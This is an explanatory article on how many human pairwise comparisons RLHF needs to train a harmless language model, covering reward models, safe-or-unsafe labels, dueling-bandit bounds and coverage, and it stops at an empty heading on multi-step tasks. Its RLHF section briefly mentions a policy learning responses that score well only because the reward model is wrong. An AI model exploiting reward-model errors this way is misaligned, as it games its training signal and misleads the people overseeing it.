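# How many human comparisons it takes to train an AI model to be harmless

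## Human comparisons, reward models and what a required number means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to make the models more helpful and less harmful. The usual unit of data is a comparison, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one on a stated criterion. For harmlessness, the person picks the response that does less to cause or assist harm under the developer's guidelines.

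Human comparisons cost money, so whoever trains a model has to decide how many to buy. Statistical formulas can give a number, but that number means little unless we know what the comparisons will be used for and what result would be good enough.

### From one judgment to a trained model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organized answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator would pick the refusal as more harmless but the full answer as more helpful, so the researchers collected the two judgments separately.

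Developers collect such pairs in different ways. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's family of chat models, annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers try to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and pick the *more harmful* of two responses at each turn. The researchers advised others to have workers pick the less harmful response, because their own conversations kept moving towards harm and were poor for teaching good behaviour. They also dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so the number of judgments collected can exceed the number of usable comparisons.

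The developer next fits a reward model, which gives any response a single score. It is usually a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a number. The fitting rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = score of A − score of B

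Suppose the reward model scores the refusal 1.5 and the full answer −0.5. The difference D is then 2 and the formula gives 0.88, so about 88 in 100 annotators should pick the refusal. A difference of 1 would give 73 in 100, and equal scores would give 50.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match people's choices. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.13 if the annotator picked the refusal and 2.13 if they picked the full answer. Training lowers the total penalty over the whole dataset, so one judgment changes the scores only slightly.

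In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the standard safeguard, which is a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Without this penalty, the policy may learn to produce responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

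No person judges responses during this step, so the comparisons have to be informative about responses that nobody has read yet. Theorists use the term "coverage" for how well the compared responses represent those the trained policy will produce. Bai and colleagues found that score differences predicted human choices quite well on data like the training data, but that scores became unreliable once training pushed the policy towards much higher scores. For the same reason, Meta collected fresh comparisons of responses from its latest models before each new round of tuning.

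### An order without a threshold

Subtracting ten from both of the earlier scores, 1.5 and −0.5, leaves the difference at 2 and the predicted 88% unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets of scores. In statistical terms, as Liu and colleagues put it, pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the constant added or subtracted can even vary from prompt to prompt. A score of zero therefore has no meaning of its own, and comparisons can show that one response is safer than another but not that either is safe.

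Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons, the preferred response was safe and the other was not. In 47%, both were safe. In the remaining 35%, both were unsafe, so even the preferred response was one Meta would not have wanted its model to give.

The proportion can be much worse. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify the responses in 43,452 pairs from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a large public set of harmlessness comparisons. It classed 82.2% of the "chosen" responses as unsafe. That figure depends on an AI judge, and the responses came from models tuned to follow instructions rather than from finished chat models. The share can be this high because the label marks the safer of the two responses, even if both are unsafe.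 Only 6,962 pairs, or 16%, had a safe winner and an unsafe loser, close to Meta's 18%.

The remedy is to collect absolute labels as well, in which a person judges a single response as harmful or not harmful. Dai and colleagues had annotators label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and then compare responses. They used both kinds of judgment to train a "cost model", a reward model in which higher scores mean more harm. Mathematically, each absolute label acts as one more comparison, against an imaginary response on the border between safe and harmful, which scores zero. This fixes the constant that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined. In the first round of training, the cost model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero, but ordered only 74.5% of pairs correctly. In the next two rounds, it put about 85% of responses on the correct side of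 zero. Ji and colleagues later checked a model of this kind against human safety grades and found that its zero matched the graders' boundary between safe and harmful responses.

Absolute labels may also be easier to give than comparisons. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a related dataset, annotators agreed on 81.7% of safe-or-unsafe labels but only 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons. Random guessing would give about 50% agreement on either task.

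Comparisons are still useful because a safe-or-unsafe label can't rank two responses that are both safe or both unsafe. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with a safe-or-unsafe classifier, training improved harmlessness much less. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Some recent pipelines classify responses as safe or unsafe before pairing them. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model from NVIDIA, developers paired a safe response to each harmful prompt with an unsafe one, using filters to check which was which.

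Collecting more comparisons also doesn't help if they ask the wrong question. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, gathered 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians, who chose the better of two medical answers and also rated each answer for harmlessness. The most preferred AI model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings and the second most preferred in 7.2%, though the models did not all face the same cases, so these rates are not directly comparable. In 46% of the votes with full ratings, the clinician had rated the chosen answer no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one. More votes of this kind would estimate overall preference more precisely but would not close the gap between preference and harmlessness.

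Even when people judge by the right criterion, a comparison doesn't record how much better one response is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no algorithm using only wins and losses can always identify the best model, however many comparisons it has. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while a rival does better on two other prompts by 0.2 units each. The rival wins two of the three prompts despite being much worse overall.

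The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each response, but this frequency does not reliably show how much is at stake. Nearly everyone will choose the text without the spelling mistake and the advice that does not poison the patient, so the frequencies look the same in both cases. The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed for every possible set of preferences. It means that some information about severity has to come from elsewhere, but it does not show that comparisons usually mislead. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators what they would pay for each improvement, which added roughly 6–10% to labelling time. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) isolates the same issue by assuming unlimited, error-free comparisons, so any remaining shortfall must come from the kind of data.

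### Enough for one method, or required of all

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of judgments needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. The accuracy target, ε, is the tolerated distance from the best possible result. The failure probability, δ, is the tolerated chance of missing that target because the judgments happened to be unrepresentative. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a developer wants the policy's average score to be within 0.05 of the best policy's and accepts a 1% chance that it won't be.

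Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked this out for a simplified RLHF in which the true score is a weighted sum of d known features of the response. Given adequate coverage, the shortfall after n comparisons is proportional to √((d + log(1/δ)) / n). Solving for n gives

n proportional to (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

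Halving ε quadruples the number of comparisons required. Greater certainty requires few additional comparisons when d is in the thousands, because lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand raises the logarithm only from 4.6 to 9.2, a small increase compared with d.

A result of this type is an upper bound, which proves that a certain number of comparisons is enough for a particular method. The same number may not be enough for another method. Zhu and colleagues proved their bound for a "pessimistic" method, which lowers the scores of responses that are poorly represented in the data. They also analysed the ordinary approach of fitting the scores as described above and then training the policy to choose whatever scores highest. They constructed cases in which the expected shortfall of this approach stays at 0.1 or more, however many comparisons the developer collects.

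If a theorem gives an upper bound of a million comparisons and a developer has 50,000, the theorem doesn't show whether 50,000 is too few. A better method might need fewer comparisons, or the proof might overestimate how many this one needs. Showing that a number is required takes a lower bound, a number below which no method can succeed in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues showed that the rate for their pessimistic method is close to the best possible, so in their setting no algorithm can avoid the 1/ε² growth in the worst case, though real problems may be easier.

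Lower bounds also depend on the goal. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) studies the case where a person sees three or more options and reports only the winner. The expected number of judgments needed to rank all the options grows at least as fast as log(1/δ) / (p ε²), where p is the smallest chance that any option has of winning. As p approaches zero, the ranking becomes impossible to learn. An earlier analysis by Saha and Gopalan gave roughly k/ε² judgments for k options, which stays finite as p approaches zero. The newer paper attributes the difference to the goal, since its own bound treats every pair of options as equally important.

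### Four meanings of "safe enough"

For harmlessness, at least four goals are in circulation, and each leads to a different count.

| Meaning of "safe enough" | What has to hold | Where the calculation is |
|---|---|---|
| The right order on typical pairs | The safer response gets the better score in a stated share of test pairs | Counting comparisons when choosing among a few options |
| Low average harm | The policy's average harm is within ε of the lowest attainable | Counting comparisons when the model must handle new prompts and long tasks |
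| A harm limit kept with high probability | Harm stays under a fixed limit, with probability at least 1 − δ | Adding a harmlessness limit |
| A very low rate of severe harm | Severe harm occurs in, say, fewer than 1 response in 100,000 | Checking that severe harm is rare |

Reward-model developers usually report how often their model puts two responses in the right order. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) defines this accuracy as the share of test pairs that the learned scores and the true scores rank the same way. High accuracy takes more data when many pairs are near-ties. A bound in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from the share of pairs whose true scores differ by at least k, then subtracts an error term that grows as 1/k². More data shrinks that term, but resolving smaller differences takes more data. Meta's results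 for *Llama 2* fit this pattern. Its safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of pairs they had marked "significantly better" and on 55.3% of those they had marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Mistakes on near-ties probably matter little for safety, so the model's overall accuracy of 64.5% understates how well it works for that purpose.

Average harm is closer to what users experience, but an average can hide where the harm falls. In Elhassan and colleagues' data, the harmlessness failure rate was 0.3% in endocrinology but 31.2% in pathology. An average can also hide how severe some harms are. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50, the average is about −0.5, which is on the safe side of zero.

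A fixed limit needs absolute labels, since without them there is no zero to measure from. Dai and colleagues wanted to keep every response's cost below zero, but this was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. Three rounds of training reduced the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers flagged as harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%, which is still about one in forty. The limit also applied to costs estimated by a model, so a guarantee about actual harm has to allow for errors in those estimates. The size of those errors depends partly on the number of human judgments.

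Ji and colleagues call harm severe only when the damage is widespread and long-lasting, often affecting whole groups. Because such harm is rare, it will hardly appear in a set of ordinary comparisons, and evidence about it has to come from absolute labels on the finished model's own responses.

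## Counting comparisons when choosing among a few options

In the smallest version of the problem, a developer has one prompt and two responses, and wants to know which response people would more often judge safer. A single annotator may make a mistake or hold an unusual view, so the developer asks several and goes with the majority.

### One pair

Suppose each annotator picks the safer response with probability 1/2 + Δ, where Δ is the preference gap, and n annotators judge independently. The majority is wrong only if the safer response's share of the votes drops from its expected value of 1/2 + Δ to 1/2 or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent outcomes strays from its expected value, puts the chance of such a drop at no more than e^(−2nΔ²). Setting that equal to the failure probability δ and solving for n gives

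n = ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²)

The table uses δ = 0.05, or 95% confidence. Its last column comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of a wrong majority directly.

| Annotators who pick the safer response | Gap Δ | Judgments by the formula | Judgments by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 24 | 9 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 150 | about 65 |
| 51% | 0.01 | about 15,000 | about 6,800 |

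The formula overestimates the number of judgments needed by a factor of two or more, but in both columns a gap ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as many judgments. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the formula's count by only 2.3.

Annotators in *BeaverTails* agreed on 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons. If every pair were equally hard, that rate of agreement between two annotators would imply a gap of about 0.23, for which the formula gives 28 judgments. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so some need far fewer judgments and near-ties need far more.

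The votes also have to be independent. Asking one person 24 times does not produce 24 independent votes, and if annotators share a misunderstanding of the guidelines, adding more of them will only reinforce it. The majority vote recovers the preference of the annotator pool, whose members may disagree about what is harmful.

A developer rarely knows Δ in advance, and so has to choose the smallest gap worth detecting. Falahatgar, Orlitsky and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, built their method on a test of this kind that checks the tally after each judgment and stops once the lead is convincing. Repeated checking raises the risk of picking the wrong option, so they replace ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ), which raises the maximum for a 60–40 pair from 150 judgments to 185. If the pair is lopsided, the test will usually stop well before the maximum.

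### A knockout among sixteen

Suppose there are 16 responses to the prompt, and the best one beats each of the others with probability at least 0.6. A knockout tournament finds it in four rounds of eight, four, two and one contests, for a total of 15.

The best response has to win four contests. If it loses each with probability at most 0.0125, the chance that it loses any of them is at most 0.05. With δ = 0.0125 and Δ = 0.1, the formula gives 220 judgments per contest after rounding up, or 3,300 for 15 contests.

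The other 11 contests can go either way without affecting the result. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, use this fact to prove that a knockout-based method works even when the losing options have no consistent order among themselves. The fixed limit of 220 is useful because, without it, a contest between two almost equal losers could take thousands of judgments even though its outcome doesn't matter. In Wang and Ding's simulations of a method that did not know the winner's margin, the average number of judgments rose about 4.6-fold each time the smallest gap between any two options halved, although the winner's margin stayed at 0.30.

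Falahatgar and colleagues use fewer comparisons per contest in the early rounds, which have many contests, and more in the late ones. Allowing error probabilities of 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and 0.003125 in the four rounds would reduce the total here only from 3,300 comparisons to about 3,160. This allocation matters more with many more options, because it keeps the number of comparisons per option from growing with the number of options.

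At 3,300 judgments per prompt, 100,000 prompts would require 330 million judgments. No developer would buy that many, and they still wouldn't cover new prompts from users. Judgments about one prompt therefore have to generalize to others, and developers train a reward model for this purpose. Theorists study one version of this problem as "contextual dueling bandits".

The same arithmetic is much more favorable when the 16 options are finished models. Annotators can compare two models' responses to randomly drawn prompts, and 3,300 judgments identify the best model for the whole distribution of prompts, provided it beats each rival on at least 60% of judgments. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) gives the example of using a public leaderboard to narrow many language models to a few for a more careful and expensive evaluation. For harmlessness,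 that second evaluation could use absolute labels.

### Dueling bandits and what "best" means

Yue and colleagues introduced the general problem, the K-armed dueling bandit, in 2009. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits." In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler pulls one of K arms, each representing an option, and sees a payout, while in the dueling version the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins. The learner can use every earlier result to choose the next pair.

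The Interleaved Filter method compares one reference option with all the others and drops those that clearly lose to it. If an option clearly beats the reference, it becomes the new reference. The analysis assumes that the options can be ranked from best to worst and that the winning probabilities fit that ranking. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) say in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* that real data often violate these assumptions.

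Later work mostly assumes only that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other with probability above one half. The losers may form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If the cycle includes the top options, there is no Condorcet winner. One substitute is the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. A Copeland winner always exists, though several options may tie.

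Another candidate is the Borda winner, which has the highest average chance of winning across all opponents. Suppose response A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.95. A is the Condorcet winner, but its average is 0.55 while B's is 0.70. Zoghi and colleagues favour the Condorcet winner because people offered A and B would choose A more often. A developer who picks the response with the highest average would get B.

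This conflict can't arise under the Bradley-Terry model, and so it can't arise for an ordinary reward model. The highest-scoring option wins by all three definitions, and cycles are impossible.

### How RUCB narrows the field

Zoghi and colleagues' algorithm, RUCB, assumes only that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. It records the wins for every pair of options and adds an uncertainty bonus to each observed win rate. The bonus is √(α ln t / n), where t is the number of comparisons so far, n is the number between those two options, and α is a constant above one half. The sum is an optimistic estimate of the chance that one option beats the other.

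An option leaves the pool of possible champions if its optimistic estimate, which is its win rate plus a bonus, falls below one half against at least one opponent. Suppose t is 1,000, α is 0.51 and an option has won 12 of 60 contests with some rival. Its win rate is 0.20 and its bonus is 0.24, so it leaves the pool with a total of 0.44. An option that has won 3 of 10 stays in, because its bonus is 0.59 and its total is 0.89.

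RUCB then picks a champion at random from the pool and matches it with the rival that has the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the champion. It recalculates the pool after each result, so an option can return if the evidence against it was weak. As results accumulate, the true winner becomes the champion more often, and comparisons go to the rivals that could still plausibly beat it.

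Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, worked out how many comparisons such elimination must take. Consider any method that performs well on every problem with a Condorcet winner over a long run of T comparisons. If it rules out an option by matching it with one stronger rival, it needs about

ln T / d, where d = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

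and p is the option's chance of beating that rival. For p = 0.4, d is 0.0201, almost the same as 2Δ² = 0.02. The count is therefore nearly the single-pair formula with δ = 1/T. With T at one million it comes to about 690 comparisons, against 150 for 95% confidence, because a method that will run for a million rounds can't afford a one-in-twenty chance of discarding the best option.

Sometimes the quickest way to rule out a losing option is to compare it with another loser instead of the winner. In one of Komiyama and colleagues' examples, the winner beats each of three losers with probability 0.6, while the losers beat one another in a cycle with probability 0.9. Comparing each loser with the one that beats it 90% of the time takes about one-eighteenth as many comparisons as comparing it with the winner. Their algorithm, RMED, tracks how unlikely each option is to be the winner given its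 losses so far. A version that also estimates the most useful rival for each option matches their lower bound, including the constant, as the number of comparisons T grows.

### Regret is a different count

RUCB and RMED minimise regret, a measure of poor choices made while learning. Each comparison adds regret equal to the average of the best option's margins over the two options compared. If the best option beats A by 0.1 and B by 0.3, comparing A with B adds 0.2, and comparing the best option with A adds 0.05. Comparing the best option with itself adds no regret, even though it provides no information.

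This makes sense for a search engine that learns from its users, who have to put up with the poor results. It mostly doesn't for paid annotation, because a judgment between two bad responses costs as much as any other. A developer buying labels usually wants to know how many judgments it must buy before it can identify the winner and stop. Harm to users during learning is a separate concern and may call for an explicit safety limit.

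Regret and the number of comparisons can grow at very different rates. With two options, the number of comparisons needed to tell them apart grows as 1/Δ², but each comparison adds only Δ/2 to the regret, so total regret grows as 1/Δ. Shrinking the gap Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the regret by ten and the number of comparisons by a hundred. This means a low regret bound is not evidence that a small number of comparisons will be enough.

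*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons needed to identify the Condorcet winner, and these match up to logarithmic factors. A method can confirm that the winner beats every other option, or it can find, for each loser, some opponent that clearly beats it. The second approach can take far fewer comparisons when the winner's margins are thin, but it needs comparisons to find those opponents as well as to confirm the results. Under the Bradley-Terry model it saves nothing, because the winner is always each loser's strongest opponent.

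Many theorems bound the average number of comparisons, but anyone fixing a budget in advance needs to know how many will be enough with high probability. Saad and colleagues proved that when δ is very small, the number needed to finish with probability 1 − δ can exceed the average by a factor as large as K, the number of options. With 16 options, a budget set at the average could in the worst case be many times too small.

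### Known bounds for picking a winner and for ranking

Without any restriction on the winning probabilities, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of options, since the learner may have to examine every pair. Most bounds that grow more slowly rely on a Condorcet winner or on two conditions that the Bradley-Terry model satisfies. Take three options with A better than B and B better than C:

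- Under strong stochastic transitivity, A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.
- Under the stochastic triangle inequality, A's margin over C is no larger than A's margin over B plus B's margin over C.

These conditions matter when other options may be nearly as good as the best one. In a knockout, the best response might lose to a slightly worse one, which might then lose to one slightly worse still. The triangle inequality limits the total drop in quality to the sum of these small drops. Falahatgar and colleagues used this limit to guarantee a near-best option, meaning one that would beat the true best with probability at least 1/2 − ε.

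Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, extended the guarantee to choosing several near-best options. Their earlier paper, *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019), studied how to find the exact order of all the options. The table gives a sufficient number of comparisons for each case, leaving out constant factors.

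| Goal | Main assumption | Comparisons, up to a constant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best of K, with a known minimum margin Δ for the winner | A Condorcet winner exists | K log(1/δ) / Δ² | Wang and Ding |
| One near-best option | Both conditions above | K log(1/δ) / ε² | Falahatgar and colleagues |
| The m best options, approximately | Both conditions above | K log(m/δ) / ε² | Ren and colleagues (2020) |
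| Approximate ranking of all K, with δ = 1/K | Both conditions above | K log K (log log K)³ / ε² | Falahatgar and colleagues |
| Exact ranking of all K | A strict order in which the better option wins more than half the time | Sum over options of [log(K/δ) + log log(1/Δᵢ)] / Δᵢ² | Ren and colleagues (2019) |

In the last row, Δᵢ is the smallest gap between option i and any other. The first three bounds match worst-case lower bounds up to a constant. The approximate ranking bound is within the (log log K)³ factor of a worst-case lower bound, and the exact ranking bound matches a lower bound under strong transitivity and some mild further conditions.

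Ranking all the responses takes more judgments than picking a winner, mainly because every close pair matters. In the 16-response knockout, it made no difference that annotators split 51 to 49 between two mediocre responses. A full ranking has to put those two in order, which by the single-pair formula takes about 15,000 judgments, more than four times as many as the whole knockout. A developer who needs only a safe response to show users has no reason to collect a full ranking.

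Unequal gaps can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. For finding the exact best option, Ren and colleagues' 2020 bound sums a term close to 1/Δᵢ² for each other option, where Δᵢ is now the margin by which the best option beats it. If one option is 0.1 behind and the other 14 are 0.3 behind, the sum is about 256, compared with 1,500 if all 15 were 0.1 behind. A method that drops weak options early could save most of the comparisons.

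However, the table leaves out constants that can be large, so two methods with the same formula, K log(1/δ) divided by a squared gap, can need very different numbers of judgments. The constants published by Falahatgar and colleagues give a maximum of about 144,000 judgments for 16 options with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, more than 40 times the 3,300 in the simple knockout. Some of the extra judgments go toward a stronger guarantee, which does not assume that the best option is at least 0.1 ahead of every other option. Clear contests would also stop early, which would reduce the total.

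Under models such as Bradley-Terry, the expected number of comparisons in Goldberger and Rudi's method matches the lower bound exactly, including constants, as δ approaches zero. This guarantee covers only that limit, so it doesn't determine the best budget at 95% confidence. They also point out that Ren and colleagues proved their 2020 lower bound for exact selection under a particular noise model with scores between 0 and 1, so the claim that the method matching that bound is nearly optimal may not hold more widely.

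### The cost of working in batches

Most of these methods choose each comparison after seeing the result of the last, but a developer collecting labels sends out thousands of pairs at once and waits for the results. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) studies how much worse a learner does when it can adapt only B times during T comparisons.

Their simplest algorithm compares every pair of remaining options in each batch, then drops the options that clearly lost. With T total comparisons and B batches, the planned number of comparisons per pair grows by a factor of T^(1/B) from one batch to the next. For a million comparisons and three batches, the plan is 100, then 10,000, then 1,000,000 per pair, unless the total runs out first. An option that narrowly survives the first batch is therefore compared up to 10,000 times with each remaining rival before the algorithm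 can drop it.

The regret bound contains the same factor, T^(1/B). For a million comparisons, it is 1,000 with two batches, 100 with three, 10 with six and about 2.7 with 14. A lower bound contains it too, divided by B², so a better algorithm can't avoid the penalty for using very few batches. But the penalty shrinks quickly as batches are added, and about ln T batches are nearly as good as adapting after every judgment. A follow-up, *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022), improved the dependence on the number of options when there is a Condorcet winner. On several real datasets, its algorithm with about ln T batches did almost as well as fully sequential ones.

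Those results concern regret. For identifying a winner, the knockout already needs only four batches, of 1,760, 880, 440 and 220 judgments. If the developer could send out only one batch and assumed nothing beyond the best response's margin of 0.1, the natural design would compare all 120 pairs and look for the response that won all 15 of its contests. Keeping the total chance of error at 5% would take 286 judgments per pair, or 34,320 in total, about ten times as many as the knockout uses.

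A single batch is much less wasteful if we assume the Bradley-Terry model, because a response's results against any opponent help to estimate its score. Ren and colleagues' 2020 review of earlier work includes methods that fix all the pairs in advance and find the best options with a number of comparisons proportional to K log K / Δ², where Δ is the gap between the last option chosen and the first one left out. These methods need roughly log K times as many comparisons as the best adaptive methods, and they also lose any savings from dropping weak options early.

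## Counting comparisons when the model must handle new prompts and long tasks

A contextual dueling bandit is a dueling bandit in which the learner sees a context, here the prompt, before each comparison, and the best response depends on that context. A finite number of comparisons can cover prompts that no annotator has seen only under some assumption about how prompts are related.

### Scores as weighted sums of features

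The usual assumption is that the score of a response is a weighted sum of d features:

score = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

The features φ describe the response together with its prompt, and the weights θ are the same for every prompt. One feature might measure how detailed the instructions for a dangerous act are. A negative weight on that feature lowers the scores of detailed answers about both explosives and poisons, so a comparison of answers about explosives also helps the model score answers about poisons. In a real reward model, the features are the numbers in the language model's last internal layer and rarely have such clear meanings. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

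Under the Bradley-Terry model, the outcome of a comparison depends only on how the two responses' features differ, so fitting the weights is a logistic regression on those differences. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed. They also limit the length of each feature vector to L and the length of the weight vector to B, which keeps every score between −LB and LB. Leaving out a small correction term, their estimation bound for n comparisons is

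typical error ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ), where γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

The "typical error" is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences for the pairs in the training data. The paper does not give the value of the constant C.

The factor γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a score difference of LB. The slope measures how much people's choices change when the difference changes. Moving the difference from 0 to 1 raises the share who pick the better response from 50% to 73%, but moving it from 5 to 6 raises the share only from 99.3% to 99.8%. It therefore takes very many judgments to tell a difference of 5 from a difference of 6. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every pair has the largest score difference the score limit permits.

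The published formula contains a mistake. Two scores between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB, so the formula should use 2LB, as the proof in the appendix does. This correction makes γ smaller and the number of comparisons larger.

### From accurate scores to a good policy

The developer cares about the policy, and its shortfall is at most the estimation error multiplied by a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is large when the best policy's responses have features on which the compared responses rarely differed. Solving for n gives

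n = C² × (d + log(1/δ)) × coverage² / (γ² ε²)

The table sets ε to 0.1, sets C and the coverage coefficient to 1, and leaves out log(1/δ). This ε is a fairly strict target, because if a policy fell 0.1 short of the best policy on every prompt, annotators would prefer the best policy's response only about 52.5% of the time.

| Features d | Score limit LB | Comparisons, γ as published | Comparisons, γ from the proof |
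|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 130,000 | 450,000 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 10.6 million | 37 million |
| 50 | 5 | 113 million | 2.4 trillion |
| 4,096 | 5 | 9 billion | 200 trillion |

These entries are only orders of magnitude, because the true constant could move them all up or down and a developer doesn't know LB in advance. But large values of LB are plausible for harmlessness. If 999 people in 1,000 prefer a refusal over bomb-making instructions, the Bradley-Terry model puts the two scores 6.9 apart, which requires an LB of at least about 3.5.

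Zhu and colleagues also prove a much smaller lower bound. For any method, some problem leaves a shortfall of at least a constant times coverage × √(d/n), so in the worst case the number of comparisons has to grow with d, coverage² and 1/ε². This bound doesn't include γ, and without γ the calculation for 4,096 features gives about 410,000 comparisons. Their theorems don't show whether the extra factor from γ, which is 26 here and 22,000 at LB = 5, is necessary.

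The same paper also covers rankings of K responses instead of comparisons of two. A ranking of four contains six pairs, but it counts as only one observation in the guarantee because the six results are not independent. Zhu and colleagues also found that, with enough data, fitting the whole ranking at once is more accurate than splitting it into pairs, which is what OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

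### How poor coverage multiplies the count

Suppose the best policy's responses have a value of 1 on some feature, but the compared responses differ on that feature in only one comparison in 100. If the feature varies independently of the others, the coverage coefficient is 1/√0.01, or 10. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this coefficient, so 10.6 million becomes about 1.06 billion, because only one comparison in 100 gives information about the feature.

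This calculation assumes that the feature matters for every prompt. If it matters for only one prompt in 100, its average value drops to 0.01 and its coefficient to 0.1. Poor coverage of a rare topic then hardly affects the number of comparisons needed, because even bad answers on that topic add little to average harm.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure, D², which takes the worst case over individual responses. With a linear score, even the best-designed dataset has a D² of about d. Replacing coverage² with a d of 4,096 would raise the number of comparisons from 10.6 million to 43 billion, so a coverage coefficient of 1 is optimistic if the model must respond well to every prompt.

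The guarantee of Zhu and colleagues also holds if we replace the best policy with any other, as long as the formula uses that other policy's coverage. A developer whose data contain little information about ideal responses can therefore still come close to the best policy that the data do cover.

### When more comparisons don't help

Zhu and colleagues use four responses to show why the ordinary approach, without pessimism, can stay at least 0.1 short of the best policy however large the dataset:

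| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

D is the best response. Feature 1 has a true weight of −1, and the two bad responses, A and B, both have it. The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one of B with C. Only the comparison of B with C gives any information about feature 1's weight, because A and B have the same value on that feature.

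The annotator in that comparison picks B, the worse response, with probability 0.27. The fitted weight on feature 1 is then positive, and the policy chooses A or B, both of which are at least 1 point worse than D. Collecting another million comparisons of A with B does not correct this. The theorem applies to every n above 1, though the written proof covers only n above 500.

The pessimistic method starts from the same fitted weights, considers every set of weights reasonably consistent with the data, and rates each policy by its lowest score under any of them. Only one comparison has tested feature 1, so A and B, which depend on it, have very low worst-case scores. D's rating depends only on feature 2, which n − 1 comparisons have tested. The method therefore avoids A and B, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

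Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The ordinary method's predictions for the compared pairs kept improving, but its policy did not. A developer who tests a reward model only on pairs like those in the training data could miss the problem.

Exact pessimism is hard to compute for a neural network. The penalty for moving far from the starting model is a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data are more likely to cover. The theory also has a gap because developers usually retrain the whole network, which changes the features during fitting. For nonlinear score functions, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that stays above zero however large n becomes. They left open whether a better analysis could remove it.

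### Tasks with many steps

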